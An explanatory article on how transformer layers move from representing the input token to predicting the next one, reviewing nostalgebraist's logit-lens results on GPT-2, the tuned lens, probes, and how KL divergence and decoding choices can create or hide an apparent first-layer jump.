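# Abrupt or gradual: how transformer layers move from the input token to the predicted token

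## What does it mean for a layer to resemble the input or the output?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of a dozen to a hundred or so layers that repeatedly adjust one vector (a list of numbers) for each word in the text. The vector begins as a stand-in for the word itself, and by the last layer it has to be a prediction of the following word. At some depth, it therefore changes from mostly representing the current word to mostly representing the next. Published accounts differ on whether this happens gradually or all at once in the first layer, as an early look at OpenAI's GPT-2 suggested. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models, but a good deal of it comes from what people mean by "resembling the input", which requires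 some technical background to define.

### From token to vector and back

A transformer's input and output are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. English text splits mostly into whole words, but text in other languages does so less often. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. In their running example, a model reads "so long and thanks for" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which might be 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

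A table called the embedding matrix holds one row of numbers per token, and that row is the token's embedding. In the largest GPT-2 each row has 1,600 numbers. Context plays no part yet: "chord" has the same row in a sentence about music and in one about geometry. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's place in the sequence, which matters little for what follows.)

Then come the layers. Each one computes something from the vector x and adds the result back, so that x becomes x + f(x). The f has two parts. Attention brings information into a position from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, a small two-step network, transforms the vector at each position by itself, with no access to the neighbours. Writing h(k) for the vector after layer k, and h(0) for the embedding:

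h(k) = h(k−1) + attention(k) + MLP(k)

This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers affect each other only through what they add to it.

The input can vanish even though each layer only adds to it. The embedding remains a term in the unrolled sum from layer 1 through layer 48, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes roughly that this additive structure ensures the preservation of information. That conclusion is too strong, because if f(x) equals −x, then x + f(x) is zero and nothing is left. Elhage and colleagues more carefully say that information persists unless a later layer actively deletes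 it. Even without deletion, a hidden state is only the total, and knowing a total doesn't tell us which terms produced it, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 12 doesn't tell us that one of them was 5.

At the top of the stack, the model normalises the last hidden state (bringing its numbers to a standard scale) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, U, to get one score per vocabulary token. The scores go by the name of logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With L for the number of layers:

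prediction = softmax( Norm(h(L)) · U )

Many models use a single matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so U is the transpose of the embedding matrix. These models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings. Tying gives "this state resembles that token" a fairly literal meaning, because a token's score is the dot product of the normalised state and the token's embedding, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. In a draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call tying the more common choice, though Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that it is not common practice above 70 billion parameters.

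Without tying, the model has separate input and output dictionaries, and a vector that stands for "Barack" in the first need not stand for "Barack" in the second. Elhage and colleagues work through the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight into the unembedding. The best such a model can do is score each token by how often it follows the current one, for example by predicting "Obama" after "Barack". So in an untied model, reading the first vector through the output dictionary might miss the input token, even though no layer has changed the vector yet.

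### The one-position shift

At position i, the residual stream starts as the embedding of token i, and the training target is token i+1. In "so long and thanks for all", the column of layers above "thanks" starts from "thanks" and is trained to predict "for". The next column starts from "for" and is trained to predict "all". Training runs all columns in parallel, with a mask that blocks attention to later positions, because otherwise each column could copy its answer from the next column's input.

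Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream as representing the current token in the earlier layers and usually the next token in the highest ones. That must be roughly right at the two ends of any model that predicts well, but how the representation changes in between is an empirical question.

As an example, Lys and colleagues took a passage containing the words "musical chord into the intensities" from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform. They ran it through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with tied embeddings. At each depth, they decoded the hidden state into the nearest token in the model's vocabulary, counting the embedding itself as depth 0.

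| Layers | Above "musical" | Above "chord" | Above "into" | Above "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | into, start-of-text marker | the |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | AnchorStyles, These | the |
| 10 | musical | chords | itself | the |
| 11–13 | musical | itself | AddTagHelper, lenker | various, WithMany, transfieras |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | Thefe, lenker | SequentialGroup, various, individual |
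| 18–20 | musical | into | individual, separate | individual |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | its | various, frequency, frequencies |
| *Actual next token* | *chord* | *into* | *the* | *intensities* |

In the column above "chord", the state decodes as "chord" up to layer 9, as "chords" at layer 10, as "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and as "into" from layer 18 on. "Into" is the correct prediction, while "itself" is neither the input nor the answer. One position to the left, the state decodes as "musical" until layer 20 and then as "instrument". Above "into", the middle layers decode to nonsense, some of which looks like names from program code. This example illustrates the shift, but it is one passage in one model and so is weak evidence of what is typical. It does show that a layer can resemble neither the input nor the output, and that neighbouring positions can change over at quite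 different depths.

It also shows that "output" is ambiguous. At "musical", the model's final prediction is "instrument", but the next token in the text is "chord". Resembling the output could mean matching the model's final prediction or matching the actual next token. Researchers use both definitions, and they differ wherever the model is wrong. Repeated words cause a smaller problem. In "a very very long time", the first "very" is followed by another, so a state that decodes as "very" there could be keeping its input or predicting the next token correctly, and we can't tell which from the decoded token alone.

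### The logit lens

The procedure behind that table is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced with GPT-2 as the test case. It takes the formula for the model's output and applies it early, to the hidden state after some intermediate layer k:

lens(k) = softmax( Norm(h(k)) · U )

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model's real output depends on h(k) plus the sum of everything the remaining layers add, and that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the logit lens to non-experts, describes it as asking what the model would choose if it had to commit at this layer.

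A course page from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University gives lens readings for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Successive readings at the last position are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The input token at that position, "the", is not among them. In Gemma, by contrast, the input token "chord" was the top reading at its own position in a third of the layers.

The lens has no trained parts of its own, so its readings can't come from a second model that learned to compute the answer. But training never required the middle layers to be readable by the final unembedding, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out that early readings can be poorly calibrated as a result.

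Each lens reading is a full probability distribution, and there are several ways to boil it down. One can take the top token, as in the table. One can ask for the rank of a particular token: an input token in 300th place out of 50,257 has lost its lead, yet it still stands far above where a random token would land. Or one can compare whole distributions with the KL divergence, which measures the average extra surprise from using a distribution Q to predict outcomes that really follow P:

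KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log₂( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and otherwise its value depends on which one goes first. Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens, and an early layer gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the final layer gives them 0.5 each. Then KL(final‖early) is about 2.3 bits and KL(early‖final) is about 0.9. The first is larger because the final layer gives half its probability to a token that the early layer gave almost none. The bottom of a tied model is close to this case, since the embedding decodes to near certainty about the input token, so the order can change how large a jump looks on a plot.

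### Probes and mutual information

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states, and its accuracy measures how much of that property a model of its kind can extract. The lecture slides of Stanford CS224N (2025) define probing similarly. To test for the input token, researchers run a lot of text through the language model, store each hidden state at layer k with the token it started from, train the probe on some of these pairs, and test it on the rest.

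Unlike the lens, a linear probe doesn't have to use the model's own token vectors. A plain linear probe for token identity in the largest GPT-2 has a matrix of 50,257 by 1,600, and training can adjust all of its roughly 80 million numbers to suit the layer. That makes the probe much better at finding information in an unfamiliar format. It also makes success harder to interpret, since, as Belrose and colleagues note, probes can come to rely on features that have no bearing on the model's performance. Failure doesn't prove that the token is absent either, because a linear probe might be the wrong kind of probe or might have had too little data.

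Mutual information does away with the reader altogether. It measures how much knowing one variable, here the hidden state, reduces uncertainty about another, here the input token:

I(token; state) = H(token) − H(token | state)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. If all 50,257 tokens were equally likely, the uncertainty before looking at the state would be 15.6 bits (it is lower in real text, because some tokens are much more common than others). If every state could only have come from one token, seeing the state would remove all uncertainty, and the mutual information would equal H(token). Scrambling the state reversibly doesn't change the mutual information, so mutual information doesn't measure how hard the unscrambling would be. It is also difficult to estimate from samples when the vectors are 1,600 numbers long.

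### Three senses of "containing" the input token

Saying that a layer "still contains" the input token might mean that the token can be decoded there with the model's own output dictionary, that a trained probe can recover it, or that someone with unlimited data and computing power could recover it in principle. Whether the input "vanishes" in a transformer depends on which of these is meant. The CS 221M lecture slides *Probes* place the logit lens under decoding information from existing structure, separate from supervised classification, which includes trained probes. Recoverability in principle is a mathematical property that doesn't depend on any instrument.

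If the token can be read with the dictionary, a probe could recover it too, because the lens is only a normalisation and a matrix, and a probe could in principle copy both. If a probe reliably recovers the token, the information is present in the layer. Neither implication holds in reverse, since the information can be present when a probe fails to recover it, and a probe can recover a token that can't be read with the dictionary.

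A linear probe can succeed on a layer that the unembedding cannot decode, as a hypothetical example from nostalgebraist shows. The example is a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. The rotation loses no information, because it can be reversed. But the logit lens, which multiplies the rotated vectors by the unembedding, returns nonsense at every intermediate layer. A linear probe would have little trouble, because a matrix can learn to undo a rotation.

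A token can be recoverable from a layer's output in principle without being recoverable by a probe. Suppose a layer gave every combination of token and context its own distinct vector, chosen at random. The map would be injective, meaning that no two inputs share a vector, and a complete list of the pairs would identify every token without error. But a probe trained on a million of those pairs couldn't identify the token behind a new vector, because the old vectors carry no information about the new one. Real layers are smooth functions, and their tokens are surely much easier for a probe to recover, but how much easier has to be measured because a proof of injectivity doesn't establish it.

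None of the three senses establishes whether later layers use the token. *PatchLens* warns that information the model relies on downstream may never appear as a top-ranked token. Conversely, a probe may extract the input token perfectly from a state even when the token has no effect on later computation.

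## What was expected, and what did GPT-2 show instead?

In *interpreting GPT*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described expecting a gradual change and finding an abrupt one. Most of the post is about the output. The logit lens gives sensible readings in the middle of GPT-2, and these gradually settle towards the model's final prediction. The disappearance of the input was a side observation, and nostalgebraist was still puzzled by it at the end of the post's original version.

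### The expected flip

nostalgebraist would have expected a "U-shaped pattern", with states close to the input token near the bottom of the stack, states close to the output near the top, and a gradual changeover between them. The post doesn't say what the U would be a plot of. On one reading, the horizontal axis is depth and the vertical axis is how closely a state matches the input token or the output token, whichever is nearer. The curve starts high because the first states are still nearly the input token. It sags in the middle, where a state is a poor match for both, and rises again as the prediction takes shape. Two separate curves, one for the input and one for the output, would look more like an X.

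There were decent reasons to expect a gradual change from the input token to the predicted token. A layer can leave its vector nearly unchanged by adding very little to it, and vectors should keep much the same format from one layer to the next unless training favors a different one. Transformer training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of each weight and therefore favors spreading a job over many layers. Suppose, as a simplification, that turning the input into the output takes 48 units of change and that each layer's penalty is the square of the change it makes. If one layer did everything, the penalty would be 48², or 2,304. If 48 layers did one unit each, the total penalty would be only 48, and the state after the first layer would have moved a forty-eighth of the way to the output, so it should look very much like the input.

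nostalgebraist thought this was a good account of why GPT-2 changes smoothly from the first layer upward. It failed only for the first layer itself.

### What the lens returned

The model was the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,558 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the main example, nostalgebraist ran it on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-2 is older than GPT-3, so the abstract can't have been in its training data. The plots cover two consecutive stretches of ten tokens from the middle of the abstract, and the model could use all the preceding text.

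The simplest plot gives the top guess at every second layer. These are some of the early guesses:

| Text so far | Early guess | Next token in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| We train GPT-3 | 000 | , |
| GPT-3, an | enormous, massive | aut |
| GPT-3, an aut | oreceptor | oregressive |
| model with 175 | million | billion |

All of these guesses are wrong, but they are plausible as predictions. "An enormous" is grammatical, "autoreceptor" is a real word, and "175 million" is a sensible quantity. By the last layer, GPT-2 had corrected "oreceptor" to "oregressive", but its final guess after "175" was a comma, which is still wrong. None of the early guesses repeats the input token, and according to nostalgebraist the early layers almost never do. Some early readings, such as "Garland", made no sense as predictions either. The guesses usually went from nonsense to words of the right part of speech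 or register, and then to better guesses, though some positions skipped one or more of these stages.

Looking only at each layer's top guess misses cases where the model's final choice ranks second, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of that final token at every layer. In most cases, the middle layers had already greatly narrowed the set of likely tokens. They might put the leading candidates in the wrong order or give them poorly calibrated probabilities, but the token the model finally chose was usually among them.

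However, ranks can overstate how much information an early layer holds about the answer. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a test of a newer lens by a self-described beginner, also re-measures the logit lens on the smallest GPT-2. Over 60 prompts, the model's final choice had a median rank between 1 and 43 at each of the eleven layers tested. These ranks seem to strongly support the 2020 result, but every reading includes the same constant term, which favours common tokens. Subtracting this term worsened the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910. That is still within the top 2 percent of the vocabulary, so the earliest layer does hold some information about the answer, but much of its apparent accuracy came from common tokens often being correct. The 2020 plots may be less affected, because nostalgebraist took the states before the learned part of the normalisation.

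The claim about the input rests mainly on a third plot, of KL divergence. In the first two plots, nostalgebraist left out the embedding because it looked so different from the layers above it that it was distracting. The third plot includes it and colours each layer by how far its reading diverges from the model's final distribution. The divergence is extremely large at the embedding, drops sharply after one layer, and then shrinks fairly smoothly over the remaining 47. From this, nostalgebraist concluded that after a single layer the state looks more like the final output than like the input.

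The plot supported only half of that conclusion. It showed that the first layer's reading is much closer to the final distribution than the embedding's reading is, but not how far the first layer's reading is from the embedding's. For the second half, the original post offered two pieces of evidence: input tokens were nearly absent from the top guesses, and, according to a brief remark, other metrics gave the same pattern.

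A reader of the post raised a more basic doubt about whether GPT-2 really uses the same matrix for both input and output. Hugging Face's version of the code gives the two matrices separate names. If the model were untied, meaning that it used a different matrix for each, the missing input tokens would mean very little. nostalgebraist settled the point from OpenAI's own code, which defines the matrix once and uses it twice.

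### "Predictive space"

From these plots, nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", but labelled this conclusion as more speculative. On this account, the model immediately converts each token into a rough guess about the next one, then uses the remaining layers to improve it. Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, but those positions have been converted too. So when a middle layer processing "aut" uses information from the position of "an", that information would represent something like "enormous" rather than "an". The model would be refining each guess using other guesses that are also still changing.

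GPT-2's design favors an early shift from the input token to the predicted one. nostalgebraist compares it with the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also refines its vectors step by step. The Universal Transformer has an encoder to process the input and a separate decoder to produce the output, so it can keep the two apart. GPT-2 has only a decoder, so each layer in which a column still resembles token i leaves one fewer layer for predicting token i+1. This explains why the input token can't stay top-ranked through every layer, but not why it should lose that rank in the first of 48 layers. Losing it in the twentieth would still leave 28 layers for the prediction.

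If the account were literally true, it would cause trouble whenever the text took a surprising turn, as nostalgebraist worked out in the comments. In the "175 billion" example, near the top of the stack, the column above "175" holds the model's guess, a comma, and the column above "billion" holds a guess about what comes next. Neither column then contains "billion" itself, which is the kind of information later positions need. Early layers can't make an exception for it, since they run before the model has produced the wrong guess.

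nostalgebraist's first thought was to repair this while the model generates text, by mixing the embedding of the actual next token into the late layers. But GPT-2 copes well with surprising text as it is, and nostalgebraist admitted to having no idea how, and that it was probably premature to help the model with something it could already do. The success counts against the strict version of predictive space. Either the late layers still carry the surprising token in some form, or other positions collect it in the early layers and carry it upward themselves.

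The lens is also biased towards this conclusion, because the model's output step turns any vector into a probability distribution over next tokens. A state that is mostly something other than a prediction would still look like a prediction, perhaps an odd one. In the post, nostalgebraist gave a similar caveat, and chose the word "lens" because the method extracts some of the information in a state and presumably misses the rest. So the early guesses are good evidence that predictions start forming early, but much weaker evidence that predictions make up all, or even most, of what the early layers contain.

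### Copying a rare word

The post gives its own example of something the lens misses. Language models often have to repeat an unusual word from earlier in the text, so it would seem useful to retain that word. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 the sentence "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", followed by the start of another, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted the natural next word, "plasma".

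At the second "say", however, the lens ranked "plasma" first only in the very last layers. Until shortly before then, the word was far down the ranking. This surprised nostalgebraist, because "when people say" appears twice word for word, and simply continuing the repetition would have given the answer straight away. The model seemed to scramble the pattern and then recover it in some other way.

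Whatever the route was, it had to run through hidden states. Once the first layer has finished, the later layers have nothing to work with except its outputs at the various positions, and the same is true at every layer above. So at each depth those states, taken together, must have contained enough to single out "plasma" at the end. The information might have stayed above the first "plasma" until a late layer fetched it, or attention might have moved it to "say" early on, in a form that the lens couldn't display. Either way, it was there for dozens of layers in which the lens didn't show it as the prediction. (One prompt can't prove that the model kept the word itself. The phrase "a state of matter" also points to plasma, and some of the prediction may have come from that.)

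A second example was text that repeats itself in a loop, which GPT-2 was prone to produce. The lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after the text had looped several times. The "plasma" case is a reason not to infer that the lower half contained no information about the pattern.

nostalgebraist considered one form in which a token might survive unseen. The state might stop encoding "plasma" and start encoding the kind of word that comes after "plasma". If every token had a distinctive enough set of followers, a later layer could work backwards from the followers to the token. nostalgebraist wasn't convinced. Each layer has its own weights, so each would have to memorise the translation separately, which seems wasteful. The earliest readings should also have looked like naive guesses based on a single word, and they were just as often nonsense of the "Garland"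 type.

### The same jump, measured from the input

The original plot showed each layer's divergence from the final output. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested plotting the divergence from the input instead, and nostalgebraist did so and added the results to the post.

The embedding decodes almost entirely to the input token, so the new quantity roughly measures how improbable each layer makes that token. A value of 10 bits, for instance, would mean the layer gives the token a probability of about one in a thousand.

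There was still a fast jump after the embedding, but it was far smaller than in the original plot. nostalgebraist used the same colour scale for both plots, with the darkest colour at a divergence of 30. The embedding's divergence from the final output was so far above 30 that nostalgebraist had to cut the scale off there, while no layer's divergence from the input reached 30.

The loss of the input token looked even smaller when measured by rank. The token dropped quickly from first place, but in many cases its rank stayed in the hundreds or thousands, while a token placed at random would rank about 25,000 on average. A plot of top guesses doesn't show this difference.

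Some tokens also kept their ranks much better than others. The ranks of the three commas in the GPT-3 passage changed in starkly different ways through the layers. In the other example, the first "plasma" was so well preserved that nostalgebraist called it striking. A constant preference for common tokens, like the one in the 2026 re-measurement, couldn't produce either result, because it would raise all three commas equally and push a rare word like "plasma" down. So the differences between the commas must come from their contexts, and the high rank of "plasma" from something in the state.

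nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve a token when it is rare or surprising, so that later layers have access to the real thing in the cases where a guess would be a poor substitute. This would fit "plasma", and it would solve the problem with "175 billion". But "G" and "PT", the two tokens that make up "GPT", weren't especially well preserved in the passage from the abstract. It was the first time the name had come up there, so the model had no earlier copy to fall back on. nostalgebraist also warned that the sense of scale behind all this, of what counts as well preserved, was a wild guess. With a few short passages and no statistics over many tokens, the rarity idea was a hypothesis to test and nothing firmer.

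The addendum led nostalgebraist to explicitly withdraw the original picture, in which the state jumped away from the input and then moved smoothly towards the output. That picture read the plot as if it recorded distances along a path. KL divergence doesn't measure distance along a path in any space, and nostalgebraist called the picture misleading. In the comments, nostalgebraist added that the new plots resolved some of the mystery.

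The addendum left the finding of a jump intact. The jump appears in both divergence and rank, whether the states are compared with the input or the output, and the input token still almost never ranks first after the first layer. The post's opening summary also stayed the same, including the statement that the model apparently doesn't "keep the inputs around". That holds for the model's top guesses but is too strong as a description of what the states contain. The "plasma" prompt had already shown this, and the addendum's ranks contradict the statement more directly.

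### One model family and one tool

Readers disagreed about how surprising the jump was. One was also surprised and proposed training a linear model to reconstruct the input token from each layer, to test whether the token was still there in a form the lens couldn't decode. Another found a big change in the first layer quite intuitive, because that is where context first comes in. A third noted that the model seemed to lose information about a token and then recover it, as other researchers had found in masked language models, which predict hidden words from the context on both sides. According to a later comment, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* had described essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

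All the examples in the original post come from GPT-2. In May 2021, nostalgebraist released a second notebook applying the lens to models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, an openly released imitation of GPT-3. Describing the results later, Arora wrote that the lens worked decently on GPT-2 at various sizes but was basically useless on GPT-Neo, where it returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. It worked a little better on the larger GPT-Neo models, where some layers were readable. Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

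If the lens can't read a model's middle layers, it will miss both the input token and the forming prediction there, so failing to find the input doesn't show whether it has gone. GPT-2 is a better case because the lens finds sensible predictions in those layers, though the input and the prediction may not be equally easy to read. The input doesn't disappear early in every model the lens can read. In Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embeddings like GPT-2, Lys and colleagues found that the switch from input to output came at around layer 17 of 26.

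## How much of the jump comes from the way it was measured?

nostalgebraist measured GPT-2 in two steps: decode every hidden state with the logit lens, then compare the decoded distributions, mainly by KL divergence. Either step can make a steady change look like a jump, or hide a jump that really happened. Toy examples with three or four tokens show how, and they give some idea of how much of the GPT-2 result the measurement could account for.

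### One trajectory, several curves

Take a two-layer model with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, where A is the input token. Suppose the lens returns these probabilities:

| Reading after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First layer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Final layer | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The original GPT-2 plot showed KL(final‖layer), which compares each reading with the final one. At the embedding, this is

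0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.98) + 0.80 · log₂(0.80/0.01) + 0.15 · log₂(0.15/0.01) ≈ −0.215 + 5.058 + 0.586 ≈ 5.43 bits

After the first layer, the same sum gives 0.29 bits. So 95 percent of the fall happens in one layer, and a plot would look much like the one for GPT-2. The later plot showed KL(input‖layer), where "input" means the embedding's reading. In the example, that quantity rises from 0 to 2.14 bits after the first layer and 4.10 bits after the last, in two nearly equal steps. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn 5.43 and 0.29 into 3.76 and 0.20, and turn 2.14 and 4.10 into 1.48 and 2.85. The proportions stay the same.)

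Nearly all of the 5.43 bits come from the term for B, which is likely under the final layer but very unlikely under the embedding. If the embedding's reading were even more certain, with 0.9998 for A and 0.0001 for each of the others, KL(final‖layer) would start at 11.7 bits, although neither layer has changed. The figures measured from the input would rise only slightly, from 2.14 to 2.32 and from 4.10 to 4.32. That starting value of KL(final‖layer) grows without limit as the embedding's reading approaches certainty, which is probably why GPT-2's embedding ran off the colour scale in the original plot.

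Subtracting 0.29 from 5.43 doesn't give the length of the first step, because KL divergences don't add up along a path. With a true distance, the straight route is never longer than a detour, but with KL divergence it can be. Here, the divergence from the final distribution straight to the input is 5.43 bits, while the route through the first layer, KL(final‖first) + KL(first‖input), is 0.29 + 3.84, or 4.13 bits.

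The choice of starting point would matter even without a near-certain input, because for small changes KL divergence behaves roughly like the square of a distance. Halfway along a two-kilometre road, the squared distance to the end has fallen from 4 to 1, so the trip looks three quarters done. The squared distance from the start has risen from 0 to 1 out of an eventual 4, so by that measure the trip looks one quarter done. This effect is too weak to produce a jump at the first of 48 layers, since the first of 48 equal steps reduces the squared distance to the end by only 4 percent.

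Other reasonable measures give still other answers for the three-token example. One is total variation distance, a true distance equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

| Measure | Embedding | First layer | Final layer | First layer's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(final‖layer) | 5.43 | 0.29 | 0 | 95% |
| KL(layer‖final) | 4.10 | 0.36 | 0 | 91% |
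| KL(input‖layer) | 0 | 2.14 | 4.10 | 52% |
| KL(layer‖input) | 0 | 3.84 | 5.43 | 71% |
| Total variation from final | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0 | 68% |
| Total variation from input | 0 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 84% |
| Rank of the input token | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The even-looking steps in KL(input‖layer) represent the model no more faithfully than the sudden drop in KL(final‖layer). The distribution read from the embedding puts almost all its probability on A, so KL(input‖layer) mostly tracks the logarithm of A's probability. That probability falls by a factor of 4.9 in the first layer and a factor of 4 in the second, but the absolute drops are 0.78 and 0.15. The two changes are similar as ratios and very different as differences, and nothing in the model determines which comparison is right.

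For GPT-2, the height of the jump in the original plot is therefore not very informative. But GPT-2 has 48 layers, so if the first made half of the total change in KL(input‖layer), it would contribute as much as the other 47 combined. The later plot still rose quickly right after the embedding, so KL divergence probably exaggerated the jump rather than created it.

### A layer that turns every vector

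A better formula wouldn't help if the lens had decoded the hidden state wrongly. A two-dimensional version of nostalgebraist's rotation example shows how wrong the decoding can be. In this version, the vocabulary is the four compass directions, each with an embedding that points in that direction, and a layer rotates every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise.

| Input token | Embedding | After the layer | Logit lens | Trained probe |
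|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | north | east |
| north | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | west | north |
| west | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | south | west |
| south | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | east | south |

A residual layer can do this. To turn "east", it adds (−1, 1) to (1, 0) and gets (0, 1). The lens then takes the dot product of (0, 1) with each embedding (leaving out the normalisation for simplicity). "North" scores 1, "east" and "west" score 0, and "south" scores −1, so the lens returns "north". The lens gets the other three tokens wrong in the same way, although a linear probe can identify all four by learning to turn the vectors back.

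Every curve researchers compute from the lens would jump at this layer, even though the layer has lost no information. If the embeddings were three units long instead of one, the lens's probability for "east" would fall from 0.9998 to 0.0001, and KL(input‖layer) would rise by 13 bits. The input token's rank would also drop.

Real models have some freedom to do this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in models, explains that the residual stream has no built-in set of directions. A layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

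### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to deal with changes of format. It inserts a learned correction, which they call a translator, between the hidden state and the logit lens:

tuned(k) = softmax( Norm( h(k) · A(k) + b(k) ) · U )

Each layer k has its own matrix A(k) and vector b(k). The vector represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. If the later layers always add roughly the same large vector, leaving it out gives the unembedding an input unlike any it received in training. The matrix accounts for changes of direction, such as the quarter turn above.

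To train a translator, Belrose and colleagues freeze the language model, start A(k) as the identity matrix, and adjust A(k) and b(k) to minimise the average KL(final‖tuned). The target is the model's own final distribution rather than the next word in the text, so a translator can't lower its loss by predicting the text better than the model does. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the unembedding is left unchanged, each matrix has 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million, numbers for a model as wide as the largest GPT-2, a small fraction of what a full linear probe needs.

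"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" justifies a separate translator at each layer by representational drift, the tendency of the same feature to take a different form at different depths. The paper measures this drift in Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. It computes a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies and which numbers vary together, and then compares these matrices between layers, controlling for overall size. The raw comparison shows a sharp break at layer 4. Nearly all of that break comes from two dimensions, out of several thousand, that have enormous variance. With those two removed, the matrices drift apart smoothly with depth.

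A translator trained for one layer also usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss, and the loss is larger where the covariance matrices differ more (a rank correlation of −0.78). Such smooth drift would degrade a lens reading gradually over many layers, so it is a poor explanation for a jump in a single layer, unless GPT-2's first layer is exceptional in the way that Pythia's layer 4 is.

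On some models, the mismatch makes the plain lens nearly useless. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens worked on the same text. They also measured the plain lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over many positions and comparing the average with the final layer's. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias that large means the lens gives certain tokens too much probability regardless of the text, which can lower the input token's rank without any loss of information. Earlier, nostalgebraist had tried to fix the lens for GPT-Neo by running the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it, but this only partly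 worked.

The lens fails differently on BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT model, where its top guess is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues count this as a fault because they wanted predictions. But such readings are useful for finding when the input disappears, and the lens did not produce them for GPT-2's layers.

Changing the lens can also change how important the first layer looks. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top guess was the correct next token in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens:

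| Reading after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Layer 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Measured with the logit lens, layer 1 adds 2.3 points, less than each of the last five layers. With the tuned lens, which is the better instrument, it adds 5.5 points, almost as much as any layer in the model. But with either lens, most of the improvement comes after layer 1, so on this measure there is no jump to the output.

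The two lenses also produce different kinds of early guesses. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the logit lens's early guesses mostly fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The paper attributes this to failed decoding, since a lens that picked tokens more or less at random would mostly land among the tens of thousands of rarer ones. In the same layers, the tuned lens mostly returns very common words. The paper checked whether training had simply biased the tuned lens toward common words when its predictions were uncertain, and concluded that the early guesses do reflect information in the hidden states.

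### What the tuned lens can't show

When a tuned lens shows the prediction at an early layer, the vector may still contain the input token, because the lens is trained only to match the model's output. Suppose that in the compass model's training text, every direction is followed by its opposite, so that the right prediction after "east" is "west". A tuned lens on the embedding would learn to reverse every vector. It would return "west" for the embedding of "east", even though no layer has run yet and the vector represents only the input token.

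The embedding row for the 12-layer model is an example of this. The tuned lens predicts 3.5 percent of next tokens correctly there, from vectors that hold only the current token and its position. It can do this because the current token is a clue to the next one, as "Barack" is to "Obama". These vectors still contain the input even though the lens can predict the next token from them, so the same kind of reading after layer 1 doesn't show that the input has vanished.

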